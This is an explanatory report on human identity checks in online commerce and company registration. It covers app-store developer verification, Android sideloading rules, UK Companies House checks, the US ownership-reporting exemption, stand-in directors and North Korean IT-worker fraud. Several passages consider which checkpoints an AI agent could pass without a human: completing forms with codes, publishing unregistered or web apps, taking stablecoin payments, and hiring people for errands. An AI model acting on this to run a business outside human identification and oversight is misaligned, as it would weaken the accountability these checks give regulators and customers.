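The check can be slow and unforgiving for honest applicants, and a valid business number isn't always enough to pass it. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Organization Enrollment Declined After D-U-N-S Verification*, the founder of a US LLC describes how Apple recognized his D-U-N-S number and then asked for a photo ID, the company's formation documents and proof of his connection to it. He missed the request because his email server was down, and Apple declined the enrollment. Another founder, in *Organization enrollment stuck 5+ weeks at "authority to bind" verification* (2026), had heard nothing for over five weeks. People rarely post about enrollments that go well, so these accounts are weak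 evidence of the typical wait.

Apple (2026) reports that it terminated 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns in 2025 and rejected more than 138,000 enrollments. In 2024 it terminated more than 146,000 accounts and rejected 139,000 enrollments, according to Apple (2025). Rejections hardly changed, while terminations rose by about a third, either because more fraudulent developers got in or because Apple caught more of them. Most of the accounts terminated in 2025 had presumably passed whatever checks applied when they were opened. The totals cover all kinds of fraud, so nobody outside Apple can tell how many of the accounts used a false name.

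### Trader details in Europe

Apple requires every developer to declare whether they are a trader under the Digital Services Act, even if they don't sell in the EU. Developers decide this themselves, and Apple's *Manage European Union Digital Services Act trader requirements* lists signs of being a trader, such as earning revenue from the app or being registered for VAT. Developers who declare that they aren't traders give no contact details, but EU customers see a notice that consumer-protection rights don't apply to their contract with the developer.

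A trader gives Apple a phone number and an email address, confirms both with codes, and uploads a document that verifies her business name and address. Apple publishes the contact details on the app's page in all 27 EU countries.

Forming a company can reduce the owner's privacy. An individual may display a P.O. box if she has a receipt or bill that connects her to it. Apple automatically displays an organization's address from its D-U-N-S record. If Dana runs her LLC from home and gave Dun & Bradstreet that address, buyers in Europe will see it with the company's name. Marta, in Lisbon, could enroll as an individual and use a P.O. box to keep her home address off the page, but she would have to sell under her own name.

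*EU App Store* (Jackson, 2025) reports that from 16 October 2024 Apple refused new apps and updates for its EU stores from developers who hadn't declared their status, and that on 17 February 2025 it removed the existing apps of those who still hadn't. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that more than 135,000 apps disappeared, according to ProPakistani's *Apple Hits EU App Stores With the Biggest Mass Removal of Apps* (2025). Apple restores an app once it has verified the developer's details.

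Many of those developers had probably stopped maintaining their apps. If Dana had abandoned her business in 2024, her app would have been removed from European stores the following February but stayed on sale in the United States. Few of the checks described so far would detect an owner's absence this way. However, an AI agent with administrator rights and access to her email and phone could have completed the form for her, because the form requires codes and documents but no face check.

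### Google Play and its twelve testers

Google Play has required a D-U-N-S number from new organization accounts since 31 August 2023. Individuals give a legal name, address, email address and phone number, and prove their identity with official documents. The one-time fee is $25. Google shows users the full address of any individual who earns money through the store. It does this in every country, whereas Apple publishes addresses only in the EU.

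Developers with personal accounts opened since 13 November 2023 also have to find testers. Before Google will publish the app to everyone, 12 people must join a closed test and stay in it for 14 days in a row. Google required 20 testers until December 2024. The developer then answers questions about the test and what she changed as a result, and Google decides whether the app is ready.

This human touchpoint is unusual because the twelve testers only have to use the app. They don't own the business, sign for it or take responsibility for it. Organization accounts are exempt, so Dana's LLC could skip the test. A lone developer may well find a business number easier to get than twelve acquaintances with Android phones who will keep an app installed for two weeks.

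An AI could recruit testers by email, pay them for their time and write up their comments, but it would need a human to pass the identity check that comes before testing.

### Verified developers outside the store

Developers could avoid these rules by offering Android apps on their own websites. Until 2026, a phone's owner mainly had to accept a warning to install an app from outside an official store, which is called sideloading. On 25 August 2025, Google announced that it would require the developers of these apps to verify their identities too. Developers would have to provide a legal name, address, email address and phone number, and possibly a government ID, according to Digital Watch's *Google to require developer identity checks for sideloaded Android apps*.

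The scheme builds on the package name and signing key that every Android app already has. The package name is a unique label, such as com.danasmaps.trails. The signing key is a secret code the developer uses to sign each version. A phone accepts an update only if it was signed with the same key, so the key shows that two versions come from the same source without revealing who that is.

To register Android apps under her name, a developer proves her identity to Google, lists the apps' package names, and shows that she holds the key for each. A service on the phone checks whether an app belongs to a verified developer before the app is installed. Google confirms who the developer is but doesn't review what the app does, according to Help Net Security's *Android developers just got a new verification layer* (2026).

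The rule covers "certified" devices, which ship with Google's own apps and services. They make up more than 95 percent of Android devices outside China, according to an F-Droid figure reported in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026). F-Droid is a volunteer-run catalog of free, open-source Android apps and one of the plan's main opponents.

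Google opened verification to all developers in March 2026. At the time, it planned to require verification for every app in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand from 30 September. By June, Google (2026) had narrowed the first stage to participating stores in those countries, and that version went ahead. As of December 2026, the requirement applies in the four countries to Google Play and six stores run by phone makers.

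From January 2027 the same seven stores will apply developer verification worldwide. Over the following months Google will extend it to all other sources, including downloads from a developer's website and open-source catalogs, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*. Reports disagree about 1 March 2027. UA.News' *Google to verify Android app developers worldwide from January 2027* says the system should be fully working by then, while Root.cz's *Google bude vyžadovat registraci vývojářů Androidu od ledna 2027* says developers should have registered by then. The second reading better fits Google's mention of "several months".

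Most developers on Google Play didn't need to act, because Google registered 99 percent of the store's apps automatically. It warned developers of the remaining apps to register them by 30 September or have them removed from the store worldwide. By November, registered apps accounted for over 99 percent of all Android installs. Popular apps dominate that figure, so many little-used apps could still be unregistered.

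### The exceptions

Students and hobbyists can open a limited distribution account without paying a fee or showing government ID. Google launched these accounts in August 2026 with a limit of 20 devices and had raised it to 50 by November. Dana could use one to share an early version of her app with her hiking club, but 50 devices would be too few for her business.

Anyone can also install an unregistered app by connecting the phone to a computer and using adb, a command-line tool for developers.

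For other experienced users, Google built an "advanced flow" for allowing unregistered apps. The phone's owner turns on the developer settings, confirms that nobody is pressuring her, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. She then unlocks the option with a fingerprint, face or PIN and allows unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. She does this once per phone, though warnings still appear at each installation.

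The delays are meant to counter scams in which a caller pretends to be from a bank or the police and talks the victim through installing a harmful app. According to Business Standard's *Google kicks off Android developer verification process, shares timeline*, the restart is meant to cut off a call or remote-access session, and the day's wait gives the victim time to think.

The advanced flow requires a human step from the customer instead of the seller. An AI with no human operator could publish an unregistered app without identifying anyone, as long as each user had already spent a day preparing their phone.

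### Ninety times more malware

Forsythe (2026), who directs Android app safety at Google, writes that the company's analysis found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. This comparison is Google's main evidence, and the August 2025 announcement had put the figure at over 50 times. Google chose the first four countries because fraudulent apps, often from repeat offenders, had hit them especially hard.

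The strongest argument for verifying developers is that it hinders repeat offenders. When Google blocks a harmful app, its anonymous author can return the next day with a new package name and a new signing key. If every app must be traceable to a verified person, the author needs another person's identity each time. Mastercard's list of terminated merchants works on the same principle.

The 90-fold figure compares Google Play with websites that offer apps, so it reflects more than the effect of identity checks. Google also reviews apps before they appear in its store, which it won't do for apps that are merely registered. Some of the gap would therefore remain even if every sideloading developer were verified. Apple has long known its developers' names and still closes hundreds of thousands of accounts, which also suggests caution about how much verification would help.

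Google or an outside researcher could provide better evidence by comparing malware in the four countries before and after September 2026. Google's November progress figures covered registrations, which measure how many developers complied.

### What F-Droid objects to

In September 2025, F-Droid wrote that Google's registration requirement would end the project in its present form. F-Droid builds many apps itself from their published code and signs them with its own keys. Under Google's scheme, somebody has to register each package name and key. F-Droid said that it couldn't force volunteer programmers to register with Google, and that registering the apps itself would mean taking over names that belong to other people.

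F-Droid and its allies, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also object that the rule reduces developers' anonymity and gives Google more control over app distribution. The author of an app that helps people get past censorship may have good reason not to give an American company a copy of her passport, since a government could demand the record or someone could steal it. Developers who never used Google's store or agreed to its terms will need Google's approval to reach most Android users, and Google competes with some of the stores that will have to apply its rule.

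They also doubt that the measure is needed. Android already scans apps for malware wherever they come from, and anyone can inspect the code of the apps that F-Droid carries.

Google has responded to critics more by making exceptions than by defending the policy. The August 2025 plan already included separate accounts for students and hobbyists. Google added the advanced flow that November, after the first wave of criticism, and has since published a guide to registering apps on open-source catalogs. Pogorelec quotes Forsythe as saying that the flow "allows experienced users to install unregistered apps when they choose to accept the risk".

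The one-day wait is reasonable for experienced users, who keep their freedom, but it serves anonymous developers poorly because their audience shrinks to people willing to wait. Google has given up very little control. It still decides who counts as verified, and it set the size of each exception. Raising the hobbyist limit from 20 devices to 50 was welcome, but Google could just as easily lower it again.

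### Leaving the stores

Dana can publish a website without a comparable check. She needs a domain name and a hosting company. The firm that registers the domain collects her contact details but, under the usual international rules, must confirm only that an email address or phone number works. Most public domain records no longer show the owner's name. A browser checks that it has reached the right domain, but not who runs it. An AI agent with an email address and a means of payment could register the domain, set up hosting and publish the site in a few minutes.

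Dana could build her hiking app as a web app, which runs in the browser and can have its own icon on the phone's home screen. It could store maps for use without a signal, but it couldn't reliably record customers' routes while their phones were locked, which is much of what hikers want. Nobody would find it by searching an app store, either.

Phone makers also have some control over web apps. In February 2024, Apple said it would stop supporting home-screen web apps in the EU, but it reversed the decision within weeks after developers complained and regulators asked questions.

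| Route to the customer | Who identifies the developer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | Apple | 99 dollars a year, and Apple reviews each app |
| Another iPhone app store in the EU | Apple, usually along with the other store | Apple still checks each app before release |
| Google Play | Google | Twelve testers for new personal accounts |
| Android outside Google Play, registered | Google | A 25-dollar fee |
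| Android, limited distribution account | Nobody checks an ID | 50 devices |
| Android, unregistered | Nobody | Once the rule applies, each user needs the advanced flow or adb |
| Web app | Nobody; the domain registrar and host hold contact details | The browser restricts what the app can do |

The strictness of these checks depends on the device. The EU has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones since March 2024, but a developer who uses one still needs an Apple membership. On Android, a developer can still sell from her own website almost anywhere without identifying herself to Google, but this will mostly end during 2027. The exceptions will remain, but few customers will wait the required 24 hours to buy an ordinary app. On Windows, an unknown developer's program usually runs once the user dismisses a warning.

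A seller who leaves the app stores has to collect her own money. On the App Store, Apple takes the customer's payment and passes on Dana's share. If she sells a web app, she needs Stripe or a merchant of record, and either will ask her to identify herself. The developer check adds little for someone who already has to do that to be paid, so Google's new rule will be most burdensome for people who give their software away.

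An AI could publish a web app today without a human and let anyone use it for free. To charge for it, the AI would need customers who pay in stablecoins or some other way that doesn't require it to open an account in a person's name, but most people who want a trail map would rather pay by card.

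## Company registers in 2025 and 2026

Since November 2025, Britain has required the people behind its companies to prove who they are. In August 2026 the United States, by contrast, permanently exempted companies formed in the country from reporting their owners to the federal government. The European Union has proposed a type of company that founders could set up online in two days, including the identity check, but nobody can form one yet.

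### Verification at Companies House

According to Companies House (2025), company registration in Britain historically "relied heavily on trust". This allowed Kevin Brewer to register politicians as directors. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave the registry power to question and reject filings. It also introduced identity checks, which were voluntary from 8 April 2025 and became compulsory on 18 November 2025.

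The checks cover directors, members of limited liability partnerships, and "people with significant control", the British term for a company's beneficial owners. Companies House will not register a new company until its directors have verified their identities. A new director of an existing company must verify before acting as one, and a new beneficial owner has 14 days to verify.

People can verify their identity through GOV.UK One Login, the government's sign-in service, or through an authorised corporate service provider, such as an accountant. One Login is free and accepts a biometric passport from any country, according to Companies House, while a provider may charge a fee. Both routes rely on a selfie unless the person meets the provider face to face or by video call, according to Biometric Update's *UK Companies House claims early success in IDV process, corporate records cleanup*.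 Marta could therefore become the director of a British company from Lisbon, using her Portuguese passport.

A verified person receives a personal code that links their identity to each role they hold. They can share it with people they trust to file for them. Under this system, Brewer would have needed the politicians' codes, although Companies House says verification makes impersonation much harder "but not impossible".

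Directors already in office had to verify their identity by the time their company filed its next confirmation statement, a yearly filing confirming that its register entry is up to date. The due dates ran from 18 November 2025 to 17 November 2026, which spread millions of checks over a year. A company can't file the statement until all its directors have verified, so one director who doesn't verify can put the company in default. Owners who are also directors had another 14 days, and some other owners had separate deadlines.

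Most people have to verify their identity only once, according to Companies House's *Why identity verification is good for business* (2025). The confirmation statement is due every year, but people normally don't have to provide a passport and selfie again.

### The first year's figures

Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that "around 90%" of live companies have complied with the identity verification rules. More precisely, 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements tied to their confirmation statement at 11 November 2026, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). Another 11.4 percent were on a "compliance or enforcement pathway", which starts with a reminder and can end in prosecution. The 11.9 percent that had not complied come to about 600,000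 companies on a register of some five million.

Companies House also reported 12.18 million verified appointments. An appointment is a role in a company, and one person can hold several. If Dana were the director and owner of three British companies, she would count six times after verifying her identity once with a selfie. By the end of March 2026, 3.8 million individuals had verified their identities and linked them to their roles, and Companies House expected another six to seven million to follow by November.

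| Measure at 11 November 2026 | Reported figure | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Verified appointments | 12.18 million | Fewer people than this, since many hold several roles |
| Share of appointments already due | 85.55% | About 2.1 million overdue |
| Share of all appointments on the register | 82.94% | About 2.5 million unverified in total |

*Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that 55 percent of directors and 42 percent of owners had told Companies House by the end of June that they had verified their identity. About 60 percent of the transition year had passed by then, so directors were slightly behind schedule and owners were far behind.

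It is harder to tell how much fraud the checks have stopped. Companies House made more than 75,000 corrections to personal data and found 14,000 inaccurate addresses for owners. A correction can be as small as a misspelled name, so these totals are weak evidence of how many invented directors have left the register. Companies House also reported preventing more than 4,200 suspicious filings, including over 2,700 attempts to form a company. It attributed this to "enhanced detection", which is broader than identity checks, and not every suspicious filing is fraudulent. The figures may also understate the effect of the checks, because they leave out anyone who gave up on forming a company to avoid showing their face.

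In March 2026, Companies House discovered that users could view and change other companies' details without permission. An October 2025 update had introduced the flaw, according to City AM's *Companies House disciplined over 100 staff for compliance breaches* (2026). Companies House said that nobody had accessed passwords or passports. The flaw was in access to company records rather than in the identity check, but verifying a director's identity is less reassuring if a stranger can edit her company's entry.

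Verification works best against people who use someone else's name without consent. It does much less to stop "straw man directors", which National Law Review's *Cleaning House* lists among the register's familiar abuses. A stand-in can pass this check, as they can at Stripe or a bank, but verification makes them easier to trace. Each person uses one code for every role, so Companies House should be able to see when the same person is a director of 200 unrelated companies. This was difficult when directors could register under different spellings of their names.

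An AI can't pass Britain's identity check without a willing human, because a company director must verify her own identity. A formation firm's signature, which is enough in Delaware, doesn't meet this requirement. Once the director is verified, software could do most of the remaining paperwork.

### Fines of £80 to £307

The first convictions for acting as an unverified director came on 16 September 2026, when City of London magistrates fined three directors, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026).

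| Director | What the director did | Fine | Total with costs and surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clothing company's director | Signed and filed accounts while unverified | £80 | £197 |
| A property company's director | Took part in board decisions and signed accounts while unverified | £166 | £317 |
| Her colleague on the board | Verified his own identity but let her keep acting | £307 | £515 |

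All three were also convicted over a late confirmation statement. The two directors who had not been verified on time completed the check before the hearing, one of them about nine months late.

The colleague knew the rule and, according to the Insolvency Service, failed to take reasonable steps to stop her acting. Directors who have passed verification themselves must therefore keep checking whether the rest of the board has verified. They don't have to check whether a verified colleague makes her own decisions or approves whatever an AI suggests.

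Fines this small give an honest director some reason to comply, since the government's check is free and usually quick. A criminal conviction probably worries her more than losing £80. But such fines would hardly deter someone planning a fraud, who already has to pay £100 to form the company. The odds of punishment also look low so far. ABC Money reports 131 other convictions for failing to file confirmation statements, in which an unverified identity made the offense worse. Those fines totaled £32,745, or about £250 each. Including the three directors, there have been 134 convictions, against roughly 600,000 companies that had not complied. Enforcement has only just begun, so the ratio should rise.

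The three directors were real people whom the authorities could find and write to repeatedly. None seems to have been hiding, so their cases are little evidence of how the law will work against someone who doesn't want to be found.

Other sanctions are more serious. Companies House has referred cases that ended in disqualification, and since July it has sent letters warning of financial penalties. It also plans to mark overdue verifications on the public register, but had given no start date by November, according to Market Business News' *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026). Gateley Legal's *Directors Prosecuted For Failing To Verify Their Identity* (2026) explains that a contract signed by an unverified director usually remains valid. This protects customers, but it also lets the company keep trading despite repeated reminders.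 The strongest part of the British system is probably the refusal to form a new company with unverified directors, because it doesn't depend on catching anyone.

### America's ownership register

The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, was meant to expose the people behind shell companies by making most small companies report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2024 and covered tens of millions of new and existing companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The register was never public, and companies reported their own owners, but it would have recorded who owned Dana's LLC, information that her Delaware certificate doesn't include.

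In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners. On 11 August 2026, it announced a final rule, effective 14 August, that made the exemption permanent, and said it would delete the information Americans had already reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the old requirement "burdensome" for millions of law-abiding owners and said removing it would not compromise national security (Bramwell, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting*).

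Only companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state must still report their owners, and only the owners who aren't American. The rule depends on where the company was formed, not where its owner lives. If Marta registered a Portuguese company to do business in Delaware, it would generally have to report her, but a Delaware LLC she formed from Lisbon would have nothing to report.

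The Act itself is still in force. In December 2025, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Atlanta, rejected claims that it exceeded Congress's power over commerce and violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the government opposed the request on 21 August 2026, arguing partly that the new rule may have left them with no grounds for complaint. The Supreme Court had not acted as of September, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026).

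Opponents of the exemption may sue too. Congress let the Treasury exempt classes of company, but a court could decide that this power doesn't extend to the main class the Act was meant to cover. Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes To The Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) calls such a challenge likely and notes that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The argument seems strong, because an ownership register that leaves out almost every American company does little of what Congress asked for. A later administration could also restore reporting without a new law. If FinCEN has deleted the old reports by then, it would have to collect them all again.

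For now, the federal government mostly leaves identifying a company's owners to the IRS and the banks, which still have their own duties to do so.

### A European company in 48 hours

In March 2026 the European Commission proposed EU Inc., a new kind of company that founders could choose instead of one of the more than 60 national forms in the EU's 27 countries. They would apply through a central website using standard articles of association, the company's basic rules. The national registry would have 48 hours to decide and could charge no more than 100 euros. The company would need no minimum capital.

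*The 28th Regime Corporate Legal Framework* (European Commission, 2026) would require founders of an EU Inc. to identify themselves and sign electronically under the EU's existing rules on digital identity. They could do this with the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app for proving who one is online. A registry, court or notary would check the application. Officials could ask a founder to appear in person only in exceptional cases, such as suspected identity misuse. At least one director would have to be resident in the EU, and someone disqualified as a director in one member state could not direct an EU Inc. in another.

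The proposal would also remove some of the repetition Dana encountered. The registry would send the company's details to the national register of beneficial owners and to the tax office, which would issue tax and VAT numbers without a separate application. A founder would go through fewer steps but would still be identified at the start. A mistake at that point would spread further, because several authorities would rely on the same application.

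Critics worry that a fast procedure could be abused. During the Commission's consultation, notaries stressed the need for checks before registration, and trade unions warned that low capital requirements could produce more empty shell companies. The Brussels Times' *EU proposes single corporate structure to cut red tape for businesses* reports that Estelle Ceulemans, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, objected that companies could register in lenient countries while operating elsewhere.

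The Council of the EU, where national ministers vote, addressed some of these concerns in the position it adopted on 23 October 2026. The position kept the fee limit and the 48-hour deadline, not counting weekends and public holidays, but would let authorities "stop the clock" for further checks. Countries could also refuse to register a company on grounds of money laundering, terrorist financing or other crime, according to Matheson's *EU Inc* (2026).

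The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament backed the general idea by 492 votes to 144 in January, but negotiations can begin only once it has adopted a position on the text. The Council wants the law to apply 21 months after it enters into force, instead of the 12 months the Commission proposed. On the Council's timetable, even if the law entered into force in January 2027, no company could be formed under it until October 2028.

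### Choosing where to form

A founder who sells online can usually form her company wherever she likes. In December 2026, Marta would face these choices:

| | British private company | Delaware LLC | EU Inc., as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available now | Yes | Yes | No |
| Formation fee | £100 online | $110, plus a registered agent | Up to €100 by the fast route |
| Who must prove their identity to form it | The directors; owners follow within 14 days | Nobody, under state law | The founders |
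| Government record of its owners | Public register | None at the state registry or FinCEN | National register of beneficial owners |
| Residence | Directors can live anywhere | No rule for owners or managers | At least one director resident in the EU |

If Marta is honest and wants a bank account, Britain and Delaware differ mostly in when she has to identify herself. In Britain she shows her passport before the company exists. In Delaware she can form the company first, but she will have to name herself to the IRS and identify herself to a bank before she can do much with it. Delaware also keeps her name off the public record, which she may value for good reasons.

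The difference is greater for a company that never needs an American bank account, such as one that exists only to own another company, because its founder may never reach the later checks. The weaker register can also make the stricter one less reliable. A British company owned by a Delaware LLC must still look for an individual behind the LLC, and that individual must verify her identity, but Companies House has no American ownership register it can use to check that the company named the right person.

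Nobody seems to have measured whether Britain's identity checks have driven founders to Delaware. A fall in British formations wouldn't show that they had, since Companies House also doubled its online fee less than three months after the checks began. A better test would be to send formation firms in both places the kind of inquiries that Findley and his colleagues sent in 2011 and 2012, and see which still offer a company to a customer with no passport.

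## One-time checks and continuing duties

Most of the human touchpoints in Dana's business are one-time checks, which a registry, bank or platform makes when it opens a company or an account. For example, a British director who proved her identity in November 2025 will probably never have to do it again. Continuing duties, such as a yearly filing or liability for what the company does, last as long as the business. A one-time check is much less useful if the person who passed it has since died or lost interest, or never ran the business.

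Courts rarely hear cases about shops that keep trading after the owner has gone, because nobody has much reason to look for her. They do hear cases about stand-ins, which are the closest evidence of how useful an entry check is when the person checked isn't the one doing the work.

### Americans who fronted for North Korean workers

American prosecutors say that North Korea sends out thousands of IT workers to take remote jobs and earn money for the regime despite sanctions. To get hired in the United States, these workers need an American identity or address, and people there have supplied both. In these cases an employer's check fails, but it relies on much the same evidence as Amazon's or Stripe's, mainly an identity document and a face on camera.

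Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong worked in a Maryland nail salon and had no software experience. In March 2023 he showed the chief executive of a Virginia technology company his own driver's license and US passport during an online interview, and the company hired him as a developer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*, a man in China, probably a North Korean, then did the work. The check correctly confirmed that the man on camera was Vong, a US citizen, but it couldn't confirm who would do the job afterwards.

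*Nail salon employee pleads guilty after holding 13 remote IT jobs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that the company fired Vong after a later security clearance check suggested he had another job. The chief executive only then showed Vong's picture to a colleague who had conducted an earlier interview, and the colleague said he had interviewed someone else. The company had kept images from both interviews but hadn't compared them.

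Three other men lent their names to overseas workers who got past stricter checks, including video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*. Fingerprinting can expose someone who uses a stolen name, but it can't show that a man has lent his own name to someone else.

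The larger schemes mostly used stolen identities, with Americans providing the addresses. Christina Chapman's scheme used 68 stolen identities (IRS, *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*, 2025) and ran for three years (Apostol, *US Resident Sentenced for Leading $17M North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme*, 2025). Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang's used more than 80 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*). The Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* covers Matthew Knoot's smaller scheme.

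| Person | Scale | How long it lasted | What ended it | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, Arizona | 309 US companies; over $17 million | October 2020 to October 2023 | A search of her home | 102 months |
| The Wangs, New Jersey | Over 100 companies; over $5 million | About 2021 to October 2024 | Searches at eight locations | 108 and 92 months |
| Vong, Maryland | At least 13 companies; over $970,000 | 2021 to 2024 | A clearance check ended one of the jobs | 15 months |
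| Knoot, Tennessee | At least four companies; over $250,000 | July 2022 to August 2023 | A search of his home | 18 months |

The searches show when a scheme ended, but not what first made investigators suspicious. Court cases also include only the stand-ins who were caught, so these durations may not be typical.

The Wangs' case comes closest to an online business. They set up companies with no employees or operations, and financial accounts in the companies' names received millions of dollars. The companies existed on paper and real people were available to open the accounts, so the usual questions about a new business customer could be answered.

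John Kurrle's scheme was much shorter. Kurrle, who held a top secret clearance while working for a defense contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to letting others apply for jobs using his identity and a third person's, according to Potomac Local's *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (2026). The applications began around July 2025, and the FBI searched his home that October, according to 조's Korean-language report for Voice of America, *미 방산업체 직원, 북한 IT 취업 사기 조력 혐의 인정*. At least 88 applications produced nine job offers. One employer withdrew its offer after noticing that the person on a video call didn't match Kurrle's age and appearance, so an entry check worked at least once. Kurrle is due to be sentenced on 28 January 2027 and faces up to 20 years in prison.

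American prosecutions have become more frequent. The Justice Department counted Knoot and Erick Prince, whose own scheme ran from June 2020 to August 2024, as the seventh and eighth such people sentenced in five months. Volz reports in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* that the FBI dismantled more than 40 sites across Texas in September 2026. An indictment unsealed in Ohio the next month alleges a scheme that ran from 2019 to 2025 and took more than $3 million from 70 companies. These figures show that many people were still willing to help, but not whether the earlier prison sentences had deterred others.

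### British directors who fronted companies

In Britain, the person who lends a name is often a formally appointed director. Neville Taylor was registered as a director of more than 400 companies. According to *Nine-year ban for prolific director in insolvency system abuse scheme*, a firm called Atherton Corporate paid him £266,914, or about £22,000 per company, to replace the directors of 12 companies that had stopped trading but had not entered liquidation. He allegedly did not try to verify the details of their affairs. Their last accounts showed combined assets of more than £8.2 million, but by the time they entered liquidation, their assets were estimated at £676,000. The Insolvency Service, the government agency that investigates failed companies, banned him for nine years from being a director.

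The Insolvency Service also banned Suzanne Harley-Davies for four years, according to its *Four-year ban for director who neglected duties*. She had been a director of two companies that supported the same scheme, in which owners abandoned their debts by selling their companies for £1. The agency faulted her for not ensuring that her companies operated for legitimate purposes. A check on the day she became a director could not have covered this failure, because it came after her appointment.

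In another case, Nataliia Fox was the sole director of a company but generally worked on the instructions of Kevin Morris, who was already disqualified. The Insolvency Service's *Maximum 15-year ban for fake insolvency practitioner* reports that both were banned, Fox for 11 years and Morris for 15.

When a company enters formal insolvency, an administrator or liquidator must report on its directors' conduct within three months, according to the Insolvency Service (2026). A solvent company doesn't trigger this report, and a stand-in could remain its director for years. Investigations by the agency now lead to bans for more than 1,000 directors a year, according to *Increase in Director Disqualifications*, a law firm's note on official statistics. That total covers misconduct of every kind, so it doesn't measure how common stand-ins are.

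Disqualifying a director is a civil matter, although the same conduct can also lead to a criminal case. Britain's first convictions for acting as an unverified director involved late identity checks and had nothing to do with stand-in directors.

### Lending a bank account

A money mule lets other people move money through her bank account, sometimes for a fee and sometimes without understanding why. Each of the three Americans whose names passed the fingerprint checks did this too, by letting the overseas workers open bank accounts in his name to receive salaries. Most of the $1.28 million that employers paid went abroad.

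In a British prosecution, Jagoda Rubaszko was found to have received a £50,000 loan after claiming to run a business she didn't have, according to an Insolvency Service statement on the archive site UKPOL. The money went to five bank accounts in Poland. She told investigators that a man called Daniel had explained how to apply and had told her to declare herself bankrupt to avoid repaying it. In June 2025 a court gave her a suspended 18-month sentence, a six-month curfew and 175 hours of unpaid work. The Insolvency Service is trying to recover the money.

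The lender needed to know whether the business existed and who would have the money a month later. Checking the applicant's identity more carefully would have revealed little, because she was the person she claimed to be.

### Forged documents and generated faces

A willing stand-in makes forgery unnecessary because her documents are genuine. Forgery matters more when no one is willing to stand in, including when an AI is operating alone.

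The official evidence consists of allegations and individual cases, and doesn't show how often the schemes succeed. In October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned ten people and one organization over North Korean IT worker schemes. According to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026), the Treasury said that North Korea uses fraudulent documents, stolen identities and invented personas, and that the networks had used AI tools to generate and transfer money. *US Sanctions Facilitators Of North Korean IT Worker Schemes Targeting Businesses* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, repeats both allegations. Neither account attributes the false documents to AI or reports how often employers accepted them.

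Criminals may not need to invent a fake identity if they can buy a real person's details. Oleksandr Didenko received 60 months in prison over a scheme to sell stolen American identities to North Korean workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*.

Peer-reviewed experiments have measured error rates, though for narrower tasks. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people in person. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed someone else, and more experienced officers did no better. In 2022, Nightingale and Farid asked 315 people to distinguish photographs of real faces from faces generated by software. The participants were right 48 percent of the time, slightly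 worse than guessing. A second group, which received training and feedback after each answer, was right 59 percent of the time.

These experiments are good reason not to rely on a clerk's visual check alone. They don't measure how often a false applicant gets through at Stripe or Companies House, where software also examines the document and a live selfie. Image generators have improved since 2022, and the software meant to detect their output presumably has too.

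### Hiring a human for an errand

An AI agent that needs a human for one task can try to hire one through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. The site lets software search for people, post paid tasks and hold the payment until someone has done the work. By December, the company's page *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles, though a profile shows only that someone signed up, perhaps out of curiosity.

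Independent checks found much less activity than that number suggests. The preprint *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers 303 listings collected two weeks after the launch. Of these, 32.7 percent came through channels built for software instead of the ordinary web page. A person can use those channels too, so this doesn't prove that an AI acted alone. The listings offered 12,049 places for workers, but very few were filled. The paper's table gives 0.8 percent, while its text counts 295 filled places, which would be 2.4 percent.

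In a peer-reviewed audit from later in the year, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May. Requesters or the site had already cancelled 531 of them. Removing advertisements and other entries that offered no task left 779 of the 981. Only 72 of those carried a label connecting the requester to an agent or bot, and they came from 20 displayed names. The label is unreliable, however, since the site had labeled every listing from the software channels as human in Mehta and Deshkumar's earlier sample. The audit also found only one listing across two rival sites.

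Both studies examined advertisements, so neither measured how much work people completed. A reporter for the magazine WIRED offered himself for hire and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One attempt is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the low number of filled places. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that researchers need to repeat the early measurements on other platforms and at other times before generalizing from them.

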